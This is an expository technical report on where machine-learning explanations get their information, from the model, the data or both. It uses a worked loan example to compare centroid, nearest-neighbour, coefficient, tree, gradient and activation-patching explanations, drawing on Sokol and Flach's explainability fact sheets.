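# Where Model Explanations Come From: The Model, the Data, or Both

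## What it means to ask where an explanation comes from

The provenance of a machine learning explanation is its source or sources, which can be the trained model whose output needs explaining, a collection of data, or both. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) gave the property this name and includes it in a checklist of 36 entries for people who design, choose or audit explanation methods. Two explanations of the same decision can read almost alike even though one describes how the model computes and the other describes what the past data contain. Someone who confuses them will look for a fault in the wrong place.

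### One loan decision

Suppose a bank keeps records of past loans. Each record describes a borrower by a few *features*, here yearly income and number of open loans, and notes whether the borrower repaid. These records are the *training data*. *Training* is a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, the *parameters*, until a formula containing them matches the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. The formula with its parameters filled in is the *predictive model*. The bank in this made-up case uses about the simplest kind there is, a weighted sum:

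score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × open loans + 0.4

The bank lends when the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and three open loans gets a score of 1.5 − 2.4 + 0.4 = −0.5, so the bank turns her down. The model's output for her case is a *prediction*.

She asks why. Any procedure that produces an answer is an *explainer*, and the bank has several. It can break the score into its terms and tell her that her open loans subtracted 2.4 while her income added 1.5. It can also submit altered versions of her application, without examining the formula, until one is approved. With two open loans the score is 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.4 = 0.3, so she would have got the loan if she had paid one off. An answer that describes how a different input would have changed the result is a *counterfactual explanation*. Or the bank can search its old records for borrowers like her and show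 that most of them failed to repay. All of these answers may be true. The breakdown of the score comes from the model's parameters, the altered application from its outputs, and the list of similar borrowers from the data.

### The definition

Provenance is O10, the tenth of the "operational" requirements in which Sokol and Flach ask whoever fills in a fact sheet to be open about a method. Here, that means disclosing the information that contributes to every explanation the method produces. An explanation usually relies on the predictive model, a data set, or, "ideally", both. It relies on the model when the explainer either treats it as a black box, sending inputs and noting outputs, or uses its internal parameters. It relies on a data set when the explainer inspects or compares data points. These may come from the training data or from the validation and evaluation sets, which are records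 that the bank holds back from training to tune the model and measure its accuracy.

O10 gives no argument for that "ideally", but a later paper by the same pair offers a partial one. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) points out that a counterfactual made from the model alone may describe a person who could not exist, as in "Had you been 200 years old". A check against real records would catch this. That is a good reason to want both sources for counterfactuals, but a weaker one for explanations in general. The breakdown of the applicant's score, for example, is complete as arithmetic, and no old loan record would make it more correct.

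O10 also offers an example of each pure case. A k-means model, which sorts data into clusters, explained by the centres of those clusters is "purely model-driven", and a nearest-neighbour prediction explained by the neighbours is "purely data-driven". Then comes a generalisation: in most cases a model-specific explainer will lean heavily on the model's internal parameters, and a model-agnostic one will lean more on data and on the model's behaviour. Later sections test both the examples and the generalisation. (O10 further recommends attaching an "explainability trace", a record of the influential training points and of the model's part.)

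### Two classifications that look like provenance

The generalisation uses terms from elsewhere on the checklist, and people easily run these together with provenance itself.

Entry F7 covers how the explainer relates to the model. An *ante-hoc* explanation comes from the same model that makes the prediction. Sokol and Flach's example is a linear regression explained by its feature weights, and the breakdown of the loan score is another. A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model is trained. One such method fits a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original near the case in question, and takes the explanation from the surrogate.

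Entry F6 describes which models an explainer works with. A *model-agnostic* explainer works with any kind of model. A *class-specific* explainer works with one family of models, such as linear models or logical models, and a *model-specific* explainer works with one kind, such as decision trees. The difference between the last two matters little here, so "model-specific" covers both from here on.

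Making an explainer model-agnostic "forces it to be" post-hoc, as Sokol and Flach put it. The reverse does not hold, since a post-hoc explainer can be built for one type of model. An ante-hoc explanation consists of parts of the model. It can report the weight on open loans only if the model has such a weight, and a model that stores old cases and copies the outcome of the nearest ones has none. An explainer that must work for both the weighted sum and the stored cases cannot rely on any particular part, so it can use only the inputs and outputs that every model has.

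A post-hoc explanation is not always model-agnostic, however. Suppose the bank replaces its weighted sum with a neural network, which chains many such sums together with a non-linear step after each. A common way to explain a network's output is to compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes. This method is post-hoc because the network makes its predictions without it, but it is not model-agnostic. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018), in a chapter of Zhou and Chen's *Human and Machine Learning*, describe an explainer of this type that needs a differentiable model. A decision tree is not differentiable, because its output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. The workaround they report is to fit a smooth imitation of the tree and differentiate that, so the explanation is computed from the imitation rather than the tree.

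Neither classification settles where an explanation comes from. It is tempting to equate ante-hoc with "from the model" and post-hoc with "from somewhere else", and the teaching slides by Sokol, in *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, make it more tempting, since they gloss ante-hoc explanations as resting on endogenous information and post-hoc ones on exogenous information. But the gradient is post-hoc and comes straight out of the network's own parameters. Here are five ways to explain the refusal, some of which assume that the bank had used a different model:

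| Explanation | Relation to the model | Works for | What the explainer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open loans took off 2.4, income added 1.5" | ante-hoc | linear models | parameters |
| Gradient of the output, if the model is a neural network | post-hoc | differentiable models | parameters |
| "With two open loans you would have got the loan" | post-hoc | any model | outputs |
| A real past applicant much like her whose score is above zero | post-hoc | any model | outputs and data points |
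| Her closest past borrowers, if the model predicts by copying them | ante-hoc | nearest-neighbour models | data points |

The last row fits poorly with the generalisation in O10. An explainer that lists the neighbours a model used reads data, yet it is about as model-specific as an explainer can be.

### What the explanation is about, how it is phrased, and where the data came from

Three more properties are easy to mistake for provenance. One is the *target*, which is what needs explaining. Entry F3 divides targets into data, models and predictions. Every row of the table has the same target, the prediction for one applicant, but the sources differ. The target can also change while the source stays the same. For example, the bank explains its model in general if it publishes its three parameters, and it explains the applicant's refusal if it multiplies those parameters by her income and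 loans.

Another is the *domain*, meaning the terms in which an explanation is expressed (entry O4). Sokol and Flach separate the original domain, which covers the model's parameters and the data with their features, from transformed domains, such as an English sentence about why a classifier gave a photograph its label. The domain can easily mislead someone about provenance, most clearly with counterfactuals. In their later paper, Sokol and Flach sort counterfactuals by "lineage" into model-driven ones, which are artificial data points, and data-driven ones, which are real instances from a data set. In a loan decision, both kinds are expressed in the same terms, such as income and open loans. An applicant told that someone with her income and two open loans would have got the money cannot tell from the sentence whether that person exists.

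Sokol and Flach's example fact sheet lists these properties separately. It covers LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a post-hoc method that generates artificial variations on a case, obtains the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results. The sheet gives LIME's target as predictions, its domain as the importance of each feature near the case, and its provenance as interactions with the predictive model together with sampled data. The provenance entry is a little wider than the definition in O10, which refers to points from the training, evaluation and validation sets, because LIME's samples need not be in any of them. The definition leaves open whether artificial points should count as data.

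The remaining confusion comes from the word "provenance". In much of computing, data provenance means *lineage*, the record of where data came from and what happened to them on the way. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) uses the word in this sense. Such a record covers the source of the data, the method of collection (people typing, sensors, web scraping), transformations such as cleaning and normalisation, and who made each change. The bank could have a complete record of this kind for its loan table and still explain the refusal from the parameters alone. It could also explain the refusal by showing the applicant three similar borrowers from a spreadsheet whose origin nobody at the bank remembers. That explanation would come from data, even though the data's lineage is unknown.

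Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, want explanations to "include provenance", meaning information about the domain knowledge a system used and how its makers obtained it. A refusal that cited a lending rule, for example, should also state where the rule came from. *Provenance Networks* (Kayyam and Gopal, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for neural networks that learn to link each prediction to the training examples supporting it. This is close to the data half of O10, without the model half.

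### Translucency, the older word

Part of the idea is older than the fact sheets. Under O10, a fact sheet should be "translucent", a term it cites from Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec. In their chapter, *translucency* is the degree to which an explanation method looks inside the model. A *decompositional* method takes the model's internal representation apart, for example by working out what individual neurons stand for. A *pedagogical* method treats the model as a black box, and an *eclectic* method does some of each. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec adapted their criteria from research on extracting readable rules from neural networks. The web page *Understanding the data* lists translucency among the ways rule-extraction algorithms differ, and points to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle.

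*Properties of Explanations*, from Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes a trade-off between translucency and *portability*, the range of models a method can handle. A method that only manipulates inputs and observes predictions has zero translucency, so it works with almost any model. A method that relies on the model's internals has more information to use but works with fewer models.

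Translucency does not account for data. Suppose two explainers query the bank's model without using its parameters. One compares the applicant with real past borrowers, and the other with invented cases. Both score zero on translucency, but they differ in provenance because a data set is a source in its own right under Sokol and Flach's definition.

### Access and dependence

The definition is ambiguous in a way the loan example did not show. "Reliance" on a source can mean that the explainer consults it, or that the explanation would change if the source were different. This report uses *access* for what an explainer reads or queries while it produces an explanation: parameters, outputs or data points. It uses *dependence* for anything that would change the explanation if altered, whether or not the explainer reads it. These terms are not standard, but the distinction builds on an observation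 in Sokol and Flach's later paper. They note that machine learning runs in one direction, from data through models to predictions, so the later parts and their explanations depend on the earlier parts.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes that chain in one line:

Y = Model(X; θ({z₁, …, zₙ}))

Here Y is the prediction, X the case in question, θ the parameters, and z₁ to zₙ the training points. The parameters are a function of the training points, so the prediction is implicitly one too, and so is anything an explainer computes from the parameters.

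Suppose the bank discovers that a clerk marked several hundred repaid loans as defaults. It corrects the records and retrains the model. For simplicity, assume that only the weight on open loans changes, from −0.8 to −0.7. The applicant's score is now 1.5 − 2.1 + 0.4 = −0.2. The bank still refuses her, but in the new explanation her open loans lower the score by 2.1 instead of 2.4. The explainer has not changed and has access only to the parameters, but its output depends on both the parameters and the training data.

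*Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations* (2024) studies this kind of dependence. It writes an explanation as expl(h, X), where h is the model trained on a particular dataset, and looks for training samples that strongly influence the result, such as outliers or maliciously planted records. The function expl can be any explainer or a related quantity, such as the cost of recourse, which is roughly how much an applicant would have to change about herself to get a different answer.

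We need both notions to say where an explanation comes from. If we considered only dependence, any explanation computed from a trained model would normally come from "both", so the label would distinguish almost nothing. The bank could call its breakdown of the score purely model-driven if only access counted, leaving the applicant with the impression that the clerk's mistakes had no bearing on it.

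Access can also mislead in the opposite way, by suggesting a dependence that is weak or missing. A badly made explainer could query the model a thousand times, discard the answers, and print the applicant's most unusual features. The list of similar borrowers who failed to repay sounded like a good answer to her question, but it does not depend on the bank's weighted sum and would stay the same if the bank bought a different model. She can learn something from it about past borrowers, and perhaps why a sensible lender would hesitate, but not how this model arrived at −0.5. If the bank's model had predicted by copying those borrowers' outcomes, the same list would have been a real explanation of the prediction.

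Outside made-up examples, where an explanation comes from is a matter of degree. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) studied saliency explanations, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to the output. They changed the inputs and the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and measured the effects on explanations and predictions. The relationship between the two was "far from ideal", and the gap was larger in better-performing models, which people are more likely to deploy. The finding concerns how explanations relate to predictions, which is narrower than how they depend on the model as a whole. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an explainer's explanations track a model's predictions just because the explainer has access to the model.

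## Explaining by centroids and explaining by nearest neighbours

The two pure cases from Sokol and Flach are k-means, explained by its centroids, and k-nearest neighbours, explained by the neighbours. Both methods place a new point by measuring its distance, to a set of averages in k-means and to individual records in k-nearest neighbours. Both are simple enough to run by hand, and eight points are enough to check what each explanation shows and what it depends on.

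### How the two methods work

k-means divides points into k groups, or *clusters*, without needing anyone to label them first. It begins with k provisional centres, which can be points picked at random from the data. It assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, and repeats both steps until no point changes cluster. The averages it ends with are the *centroids*. A new point goes to the cluster with the nearest centroid.

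Take these eight points, each with two features:

- group A: (1,1), (2,1), (1,2), (2,2)
- group B: (6,5), (7,5), (6,6), (9,8)

Each point could be a borrower, with income and debt as coordinates on some convenient scale. Set k to 2, and suppose the algorithm starts badly, with centres at (1,1) and (1,2). In the first round, (1,1) and (2,1) go to the first centre and the other six points go to the second, so the averages are (1.5, 1) and roughly (5.2, 4.7). Now (1,2) and (2,2) lie closer to the first centre and switch to it. The averages become (1.5, 1.5) and (7, 6). Another round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops with exactly groups A and B. (A bad start does not always wash out like this. When the groups are less clearly separated, different starting centres can produce different clusters.)

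k-nearest neighbours needs labels, so suppose that someone has marked the eight points A or B. The method has almost no training stage. As scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors*, a manual page for a widely used machine learning library, puts it, the method "simply stores instances of the training data". When a new point arrives, it measures the distance to every stored point, picks the k closest, and gives the new point whichever label most of them have.

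### The two labels as arguments

Sokol and Flach state their labels without arguing for them, but the reasoning is easy to supply. For centroids it goes like this:

1. A trained k-means model places a point by comparing it with the centroids.
2. The centroids are the model's parameters, and once the algorithm has computed them the model no longer needs the training points.
3. So an explanation that cites the centroids uses only the model's parameters.
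4. An explanation that uses only the model's parameters is purely model-driven.
5. Therefore the centroid explanation is purely model-driven.

And for neighbours:

1. A k-nearest-neighbours model classifies a point by the votes of the k closest stored points.
2. The stored points are training data.
3. So an explanation that lists those k points uses only data.
4. An explanation that uses only data is purely data-driven.
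5. Therefore the neighbour explanation is purely data-driven.

Both arguments work if "uses" refers only to what the explanation cites, but step 3 fails in both if it refers to everything the explanation depends on.

### One query, two answers

Let the new point be (4,4). Its distance to the centroid of A is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54, and its distance to the centroid of B is √(3² + 2²) = 3.61. k-means narrowly assigns it to A. The explanation is that (4,4) is closer to A's centroid, (1.5, 1.5), than to B's, (7, 6).

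For k-nearest neighbours we need the distance to each stored point:

| Stored point | Group | Distance to (4,4) |
|---|---|---|
| (6,5) | B | 2.24 |
| (2,2) | A | 2.83 |
| (6,6) | B | 2.83 |
| (7,5) | B | 3.16 |
| (2,1) | A | 3.61 |
| (1,2) | A | 3.61 |
| (1,1) | A | 4.24 |
| (9,8) | B | 6.40 |

With k = 3 the voters are (6,5), (2,2) and (6,6), and B wins by two votes to one.

The methods give different answers because of the point (9,8), which pulls B's centroid away from the query but is much too far away to be one of the three neighbours. If we delete it and rerun both methods, B's centroid moves to (6.33, 5.33), only 2.69 from the query, so k-means now assigns the query to B. The three neighbours and their vote stay the same. Deleting a data point therefore reversed the answer behind the "purely model-driven" explanation but not the one behind the "purely data-driven" explanation.

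### What lies behind a centroid

An explainer that reports centroids has access only to parameters. The parameters, though, are averages, so a centroid depends on every point in its cluster. Each of the n points carries a weight of 1/n. Slide (9,8) four units to the right and the centroid of B moves one unit to the right, because B has four members. Deleting a point x from a cluster with centroid μ moves the centroid to

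μ + (μ − x) / (n − 1)

provided that no other point changes cluster. Here μ − x is (−2, −2), a third of which is (−0.67, −0.67), and that takes (7, 6) to (6.33, 5.33).

The formula also shows why one record in a large cluster has too little effect to notice. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) used a trained language model to turn texts into lists of numbers, fitted simple classifiers to those numbers, and counted how many training examples they had to remove before a given prediction changed. One dataset contained 9,900 statements that people had rated for offensiveness, and the other about 569,000 pairs of sentences labelled by how the second relates to the first. Their k-means classifier needed a median of 6,377 removals on the statements and 140,523 on the sentence pairs. For k-nearest neighbours, the medians were 211 and 77.5. The search was greedy, so smaller sets may exist,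 but the search alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Su and colleagues attribute the gap to clusters in which most members share a label, so that many must be removed before another label becomes the most common.

A prediction that doesn't change when thousands of records are removed still depends on what those records have in common, though hardly at all on any one of them. Pointing to a bad record is therefore unlikely to help much in contesting a decision. But a systematic error, such as a clerk mislabelling every third loan, would show up in the centroid.

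### What lies behind a list of neighbours

The neighbour explanation consists entirely of data, but it lists three points because somebody set k = 3. With k = 7, every stored point except (9,8) votes and A wins by four votes to three, so the answer changes even though the data are the same.

This is also a problem for short explanations. Su and colleagues point out that if a model uses many neighbours and the explanation shows only a few, those few can contradict the prediction. Here, a seven-neighbour model predicts A, but the three closest neighbours are mostly B. They suggest showing the nearest points whose majority matches the prediction. That makes the explanation coherent, though in this case it would also hide how close the vote was.

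Both explanations also depend on how somebody chose to measure distance, and on what scale. Suppose the bank records the second feature in half-units, so that all its values double. The query becomes (4,8) and the stored point (2,2) becomes (2,4), so the distance between them rises from 2.83 to √(2² + 4²) = 4.47. The point (7,5), now (7,10), is only 3.61 away and takes second place. The old (2,2) and the old (6,6), which belong to different groups, tie for third. According to scikit-learn's manual, the order of the training data decides such ties. B wins either way, but the applicant would see a unanimous vote or a split one depending on which of the two rows comes first. The same doubling also changes the k-means result to B, because the query is now 5.59 from the centroid of A and 5.00 from that of B.

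The effect is stronger in real data. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* fits a 20-neighbour classifier to wines using their proline (an amino acid, with values up to about 1,000) and their hue (with values in single or low double digits). Without scaling, proline largely determines the distances between wines. After *standardisation*, which gives every feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both features count about equally, and the page calls the two results "completely different models".

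I think scale belongs to the model, although one could argue that it belongs to the data because it depends only on the units in which the records were written. The scaling rule also has to apply to the query and to any new records, so it is part of the procedure that turns inputs into predictions, which is what a model is. Standardisation makes the model and the data even harder to separate, because the standard deviation comes from all the training points. If the bank standardised our eight points, deleting (9,8) would slightly change every distance to the query, though not by enough to change the three neighbours.

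The label "purely data-driven" is partly justified. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers do not explicitly build a model from the training data, and rely on a similarity measure to find the neighbours. If there is no model, an explanation can hardly come from one. But the similarity measure plays the role of a model, because it determines which differences between two borrowers matter, much as the weights do in a linear score.

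Calling (6,5), (2,2) and (6,6) the nearest points also makes a claim about the whole data set, because it implies that no other stored point is nearer. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) notes that a person cannot easily check such a claim unless the stored set is available. Deleting (9,8) did not change the list, but moving it to (5,4) would have put it at the top. So the list depends on the distant points too, but only on their being farther away than the listed ones.

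### Parameters that are also data points

Both arguments assume that parameters and data points are different things, but in k-means they can be the same. If the eight points are divided into eight clusters, each point becomes its own centroid. The centroid nearest to (4,4) is then (6,5), which is also its nearest neighbour in the data. Assigning a new point to its closest centroid is always a nearest-neighbour search with k = 1, carried out on averages instead of records. When each average covers a single record, the model-driven and data-driven explanations consist of the same point.

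*k-medoids* resembles k-means, but the centre of each cluster has to be one of its members, namely the one with the smallest total distance to the others. In group B, (7,5) and (6,6) tie with a total of 6.02 each, so the algorithm would store one of them. The centre is then both a parameter of the model and a real borrower, so an explanation that cites it draws on the model and also shows data. The explanation also depends on records that it does not show. Removing (9,8) would change the centre of B to (6,5), even if the record of the old centre stayed the same.

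A *support vector machine* is a more awkward case because its parameters are a mixture. It separates two groups with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. The points at the edge of the gap are the *support vectors*, and they are the only training points that the finished model needs, as scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* explains. For the eight points and a straight boundary, the support vectors are (2,2) and (6,5). The score for a new point x is

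score(x) = 0.08 × (6,5)·x − 0.08 × (2,2)·x − 2.12

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A positive score means B. For (4,4) the score is 0.08 × 44 − 0.08 × 16 − 2.12 = 0.12, so the answer is B, just about. The model contains three fitted numbers and two borrowers. Deleting (9,8) has no effect on it at all.

For a straight boundary, however, we can multiply the formula out. With x₁ and x₂ for the two coordinates of x, it becomes

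score(x) = 0.32x₁ + 0.24x₂ − 2.12

This gives the same score as the first version for every possible input, but it no longer contains the two borrowers' data. An explainer would find training data in the first version and only weights in the second. It would be odd if the origin of an explanation depended on which version the bank had saved, though the choice does matter to the two borrowers, whose data is kept only in the first. When the boundary is curved, the software usually has to keep the training points, because the formula no longer reduces to one weight per feature.

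The ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, says in its guidance that support vector machines and k-nearest-neighbours models contain some of their training data "in the model itself". If those data are personal, handing over the model counts as a transfer of personal data. Sokol and Flach warn in their entry on information leakage that explanations of either kind of model can expose training points. They suggest explaining with aggregated data or blurring the values. For a nearest-neighbour model, aggregating would mean replacing the neighbours with something like a centroid.

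### One model, more than one source

The labels apply to explanations, not to the models themselves. In the experiments by Su and colleagues, a centroid is an average of long lists of numbers produced by a language model, which a reader cannot interpret. Their k-means classifier can predict without the training texts, but to explain a prediction, they have to return to the texts behind the centroid and show the most central ones. Sokol and Flach's model-driven example uses the same kind of model, but here the explanation consists of training data.

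The reverse happens with neighbours. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) says that people traditionally regard these models as "self-interpretable" because they identify the training points that settle a classification. But when there are many features, the neighbours may themselves be too complicated to interpret. The paper therefore turns to explanations in terms of features, including counterfactuals. For one of its datasets, this means finding the smallest change among 784 features that alters the class. Our query has a simple counterfactual. If its first feature had been 3 instead of 4, its two nearest neighbours would have been (2,2) and (1,2), and the three-neighbour vote would have gone to A. The applicant can learn that this change would have altered the prediction without seeing anyone else's record.

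A centroid can describe how a model divides up new points, or it can summarise the points that produced it. Sokol treats centroids elsewhere as belonging to the model, but *Explaining Data*, a set of Sokol's teaching slides, aims to explain the data. It shows clusters and their centroids for a well-known set of flower measurements, apparently under the heading "Instance-based Explainability".

### In defence of the labels

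The best defence of the labels "purely model-driven" and "purely data-driven" is that they are meant to describe what an explanation shows, not everything it depends on. Sokol and Flach's wording supports this reading. They call the neighbour explanation data-driven when it works "by accounting only for" the k closest points, which restricts the explanation's content. They also ask for a separate explainability trace, which would have little to add if the label already covered every dependence. On this reading, a fact sheet could call the k-means explanation of (4,4) model-driven, and the trace would record that (9,8) determined the outcome. For the neighbour explanation, the trace would record k = 3, the distance measure and the scale of each feature.

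I find this mostly convincing. A label for what the explanation shows is useful because the bank can use it to check whether an applicant will see averages or other customers' records. But the same entry defines provenance as the information that contributes to an explanation, and (9,8) contributed to the centroid. The defence also works only if we can tell parameters from data points by looking at them. A medoid is both a parameter and a data point, so "purely" doesn't fit it on any reading.

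## Model-specific explainers: reading the model's internals

Sokol and Flach expect a model-specific explainer to rely heavily on the model's internal parameters. Nearest neighbours are an exception, but explainers for linear models, decision trees and neural networks all use numbers from inside the model. Those numbers rarely mean much until someone compares them with an average, a reference input or a second run of the model, and the comparison often uses data.

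### Coefficients

The *coefficients* of a linear model are the numbers that multiply its features. In the bank's formula they are 0.05 for income, measured in thousands, and −0.8 for open loans. Reading them off is ante-hoc and takes no computation, but their sizes depend on the features' units, so comparing them can mislead. With income in thousands, a loan seems to matter sixteen times as much as income. If the bank switches to units of 100,000, the income coefficient becomes 5 and income seems to matter about six times as much as loans, even though every applicant's score stays the same.

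The usual remedy is standardisation. Suppose the incomes of past borrowers have a mean of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000, and their open loans have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The formula becomes

score = 1.0 × standardised income − 0.8 × standardised loans + 0.8

Now income ranks slightly ahead. At a bank whose borrowers had more similar incomes, with a standard deviation of 10,000, the same lending rule would have an income coefficient of 0.5, and loans would rank first. Standardising removes the arbitrary units, but the ranking then depends on how widely incomes vary in the bank's records.

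The breakdown also depends on the mean. The applicant earns 30,000, half a standard deviation below the mean, so her income now contributes −0.5, whereas in the original breakdown it added 1.5. Her three loans contribute −0.8, and with the constant the total is again −0.5. Both breakdowns are correct arithmetic for the same model and the same refusal. They differ because the original compares her with someone who earns nothing, while the new one compares her with the average borrower, whose income the bank can calculate only from its data.

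### Paths through a decision tree

A decision tree runs each input through a series of yes-or-no tests and returns the answer stored at the end of the path, the *leaf*. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists decision trees among the ante-hoc methods because people can follow them without a separate tool. Suppose the bank's tree first checks whether an applicant has more than two open loans. If so, it checks whether their income exceeds 45,000 and refuses the application if it doesn't. The applicant's path is the explanation for her refusal: she has more than two open loans and earns 45,000 or less.

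Changing the units of income has no effect here, because the threshold changes with the incomes and everyone follows the same path. The training data affect the path through the thresholds. Learning algorithms commonly place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training records, so 45,000 could come from one borrower who earned 44,000 and another who earned 46,000. Suppose the bank deletes the first record and the next income down is 38,000. If the algorithm still splits between the same two groups, the threshold drops to 42,000, and an applicant with three loans and an income of 43,000 is now approved. A single record has a weight of only 1/n in a centroid, but it can move a threshold by thousands. The change affects only applicants whose incomes fall between the old and new thresholds.

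A leaf usually also stores counts of the training records that reached it, such as 31 defaults among 40 borrowers. If the bank quotes those figures to the applicant, it gives her a statistic about past customers that it read from the model.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A neural network has far too many weights to read one by one. The simplest alternative is to compute the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ of an output f with respect to a feature xᵢ, which software does by working backwards through the layers. In a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, so gradients depend on units just as coefficients do.

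The gradient can also be zero for a feature that affects the prediction. Suppose a network's score rises by 1 as income goes from zero to 40,000 and then stays flat. For someone earning 60,000, the gradient with respect to income is zero, although her score would be 1 point lower if she had no income. This violates a condition that Wang and colleagues call *sensitivity*, which requires a feature to get a non-zero importance score if changing it changes the prediction.

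*Integrated gradients*, a method from 2017, deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real case. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the first factor is the feature's total change. With a baseline of zero income, the slope is 1/40 per thousand for the first two-thirds of the path and zero for the rest. The average is 1/60, and multiplying by 60 gives income a score of 1. With a baseline of 50,000, the whole path is flat, so income's score is 0.

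The two answers differ because the scores must add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*, and changing the baseline x′ changes that total. For the bank's linear formula, the integral reduces to the coefficient times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The applicant's income therefore scores +1.5 with a baseline of zero and −0.5 with the average borrower as the baseline, the same two numbers as before. An explainer that uses zeros or a black image needs no data set for this step, but one that uses an average input does. The network doesn't determine which baseline is right. Wang and colleagues point out that finding a score for each feature from a single prediction has infinitely many solutions. They add that axioms such as completeness narrow the choice but may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

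Another of their axioms, *implementation invariance*, requires two models that compute the same function to get the same scores, even if their internals differ. The support vector machine in the previous section has a gradient of (0.32, 0.24) whether it is stored with two borrowers in it or as bare weights. So an explainer can read every parameter of a model and still produce an explanation that depends only on how the model's outputs respond to its inputs. *Guided backpropagation*, by contrast, discards negative signals at certain steps on the way back through the network, so its result can depend on the network's internal structure. According to Wang and colleagues, it also cannot identify features that lower the output.

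### Removing and replacing components

Gradients with respect to the input say little about which parts of a network do the work. That is the aim of *component attribution*, which scores internal parts such as neurons or layers. Take a toy network for the bank with two internal units, where income is in thousands:

- h₁ = max(0, income/10 − 2)
- h₂ = max(0, open loans − 1)
- score = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

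For the applicant, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2, so the score is again −0.5. *Ablation* reruns the network with one unit switched off. With h₂ set to 0, the score is 1.5, so the second unit lowered it by 2.

In normal use, however, a unit's activation may almost never be zero, in which case ablating it puts the network in a state that no real applicant would produce. A common alternative is to replace the activation with its average over some set of inputs. The unit's contribution then depends on which inputs are chosen, even for the same network and applicant. If h₂ averages 0.5 over last year's applicants, the altered score is 1.0 and the unit's contribution shrinks to −1.5. Over a set of heavily indebted applicants, h₂ might average 2, which would make the contribution zero.

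*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a particular run instead. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three runs: a clean one, a corrupted one, and a corrupted one in which a single component gets its clean value back. To corrupt the applicant's run, the bank could change her income to 40,000 and her open loans to one:

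| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Corrupted | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted, h₁ restored | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Corrupted, h₂ restored | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Restoring h₂ recovers 2 of the 3 points between the clean and corrupted scores, and restoring h₁ recovers the remaining point. If the bank had changed only the number of loans, h₁ would have been 1 in both runs and its score would have been zero. The scores therefore depend on the corrupted input, just as integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. Researchers can make them less dependent on one arbitrary choice by averaging the results of several corrupted runs, each with different random noise.

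Patching thousands of components one at a time is slow. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together by multiplying each component's difference between the two runs by the gradient of the output with respect to that component. This is an approximation in real networks, though it is exact in the toy network because the score is a sum of the two units.

Patching is post-hoc, like the gradient, but both are as model-specific as reading a coefficient.

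### One technique, three kinds of attribution

Zhang and colleagues argue that these component attribution methods closely resemble *feature attribution*, which scores inputs, and *training data attribution*, which scores training points. Separate research communities developed the three, but all use perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. The similarity is clearest among the perturbation methods. *Occlusion* covers part of an image with a grey square and measures how the prediction changes. *Leave-one-out* removes a training point, retrains the model and measures the change. *Causal tracing*, also called activation patching, alters activations inside the network.

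Because these methods are so similar, the technique alone doesn't show whether an explanation comes from the model, the data, or both. Occlusion requires only the ability to send images to the model, without access to its internals. Leave-one-out requires the training set and a way to rerun the training. Causal tracing requires the model's activations, which is why Zhang and colleagues call component attribution "inherently model-specific". They also acknowledge a case for keeping the fields separate, since each has its own goals and natural points of comparison, such as model pruning for components and data selection for training points. These differences matter more than the shared mathematics to someone who wants to know what an explanation relies on.

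### Features learned from a corpus

Attributing an output to a neuron helps only if somebody knows what the neuron stands for. *Concept-based explanations* are meant to identify this by checking which internal activity goes with which label in a *probe data set*, a collection of examples that people have labelled with concepts such as "grass" or "wheel". Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the same model can get quite different explanations depending on the probe data set.

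*Sparse autoencoders* need no labelled concepts. They address the problem that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder of this kind approximates a layer's activation vector x as a weighted sum of learned directions, its *features*:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the directions, and the z's are weights that are nearly all zero for any one input. *Position* (2025) gives the intuition that a whole data set may span many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few. The public autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, have 32,768 features and use 16 at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of using only a few features at a time to decades of work on sparse coding.

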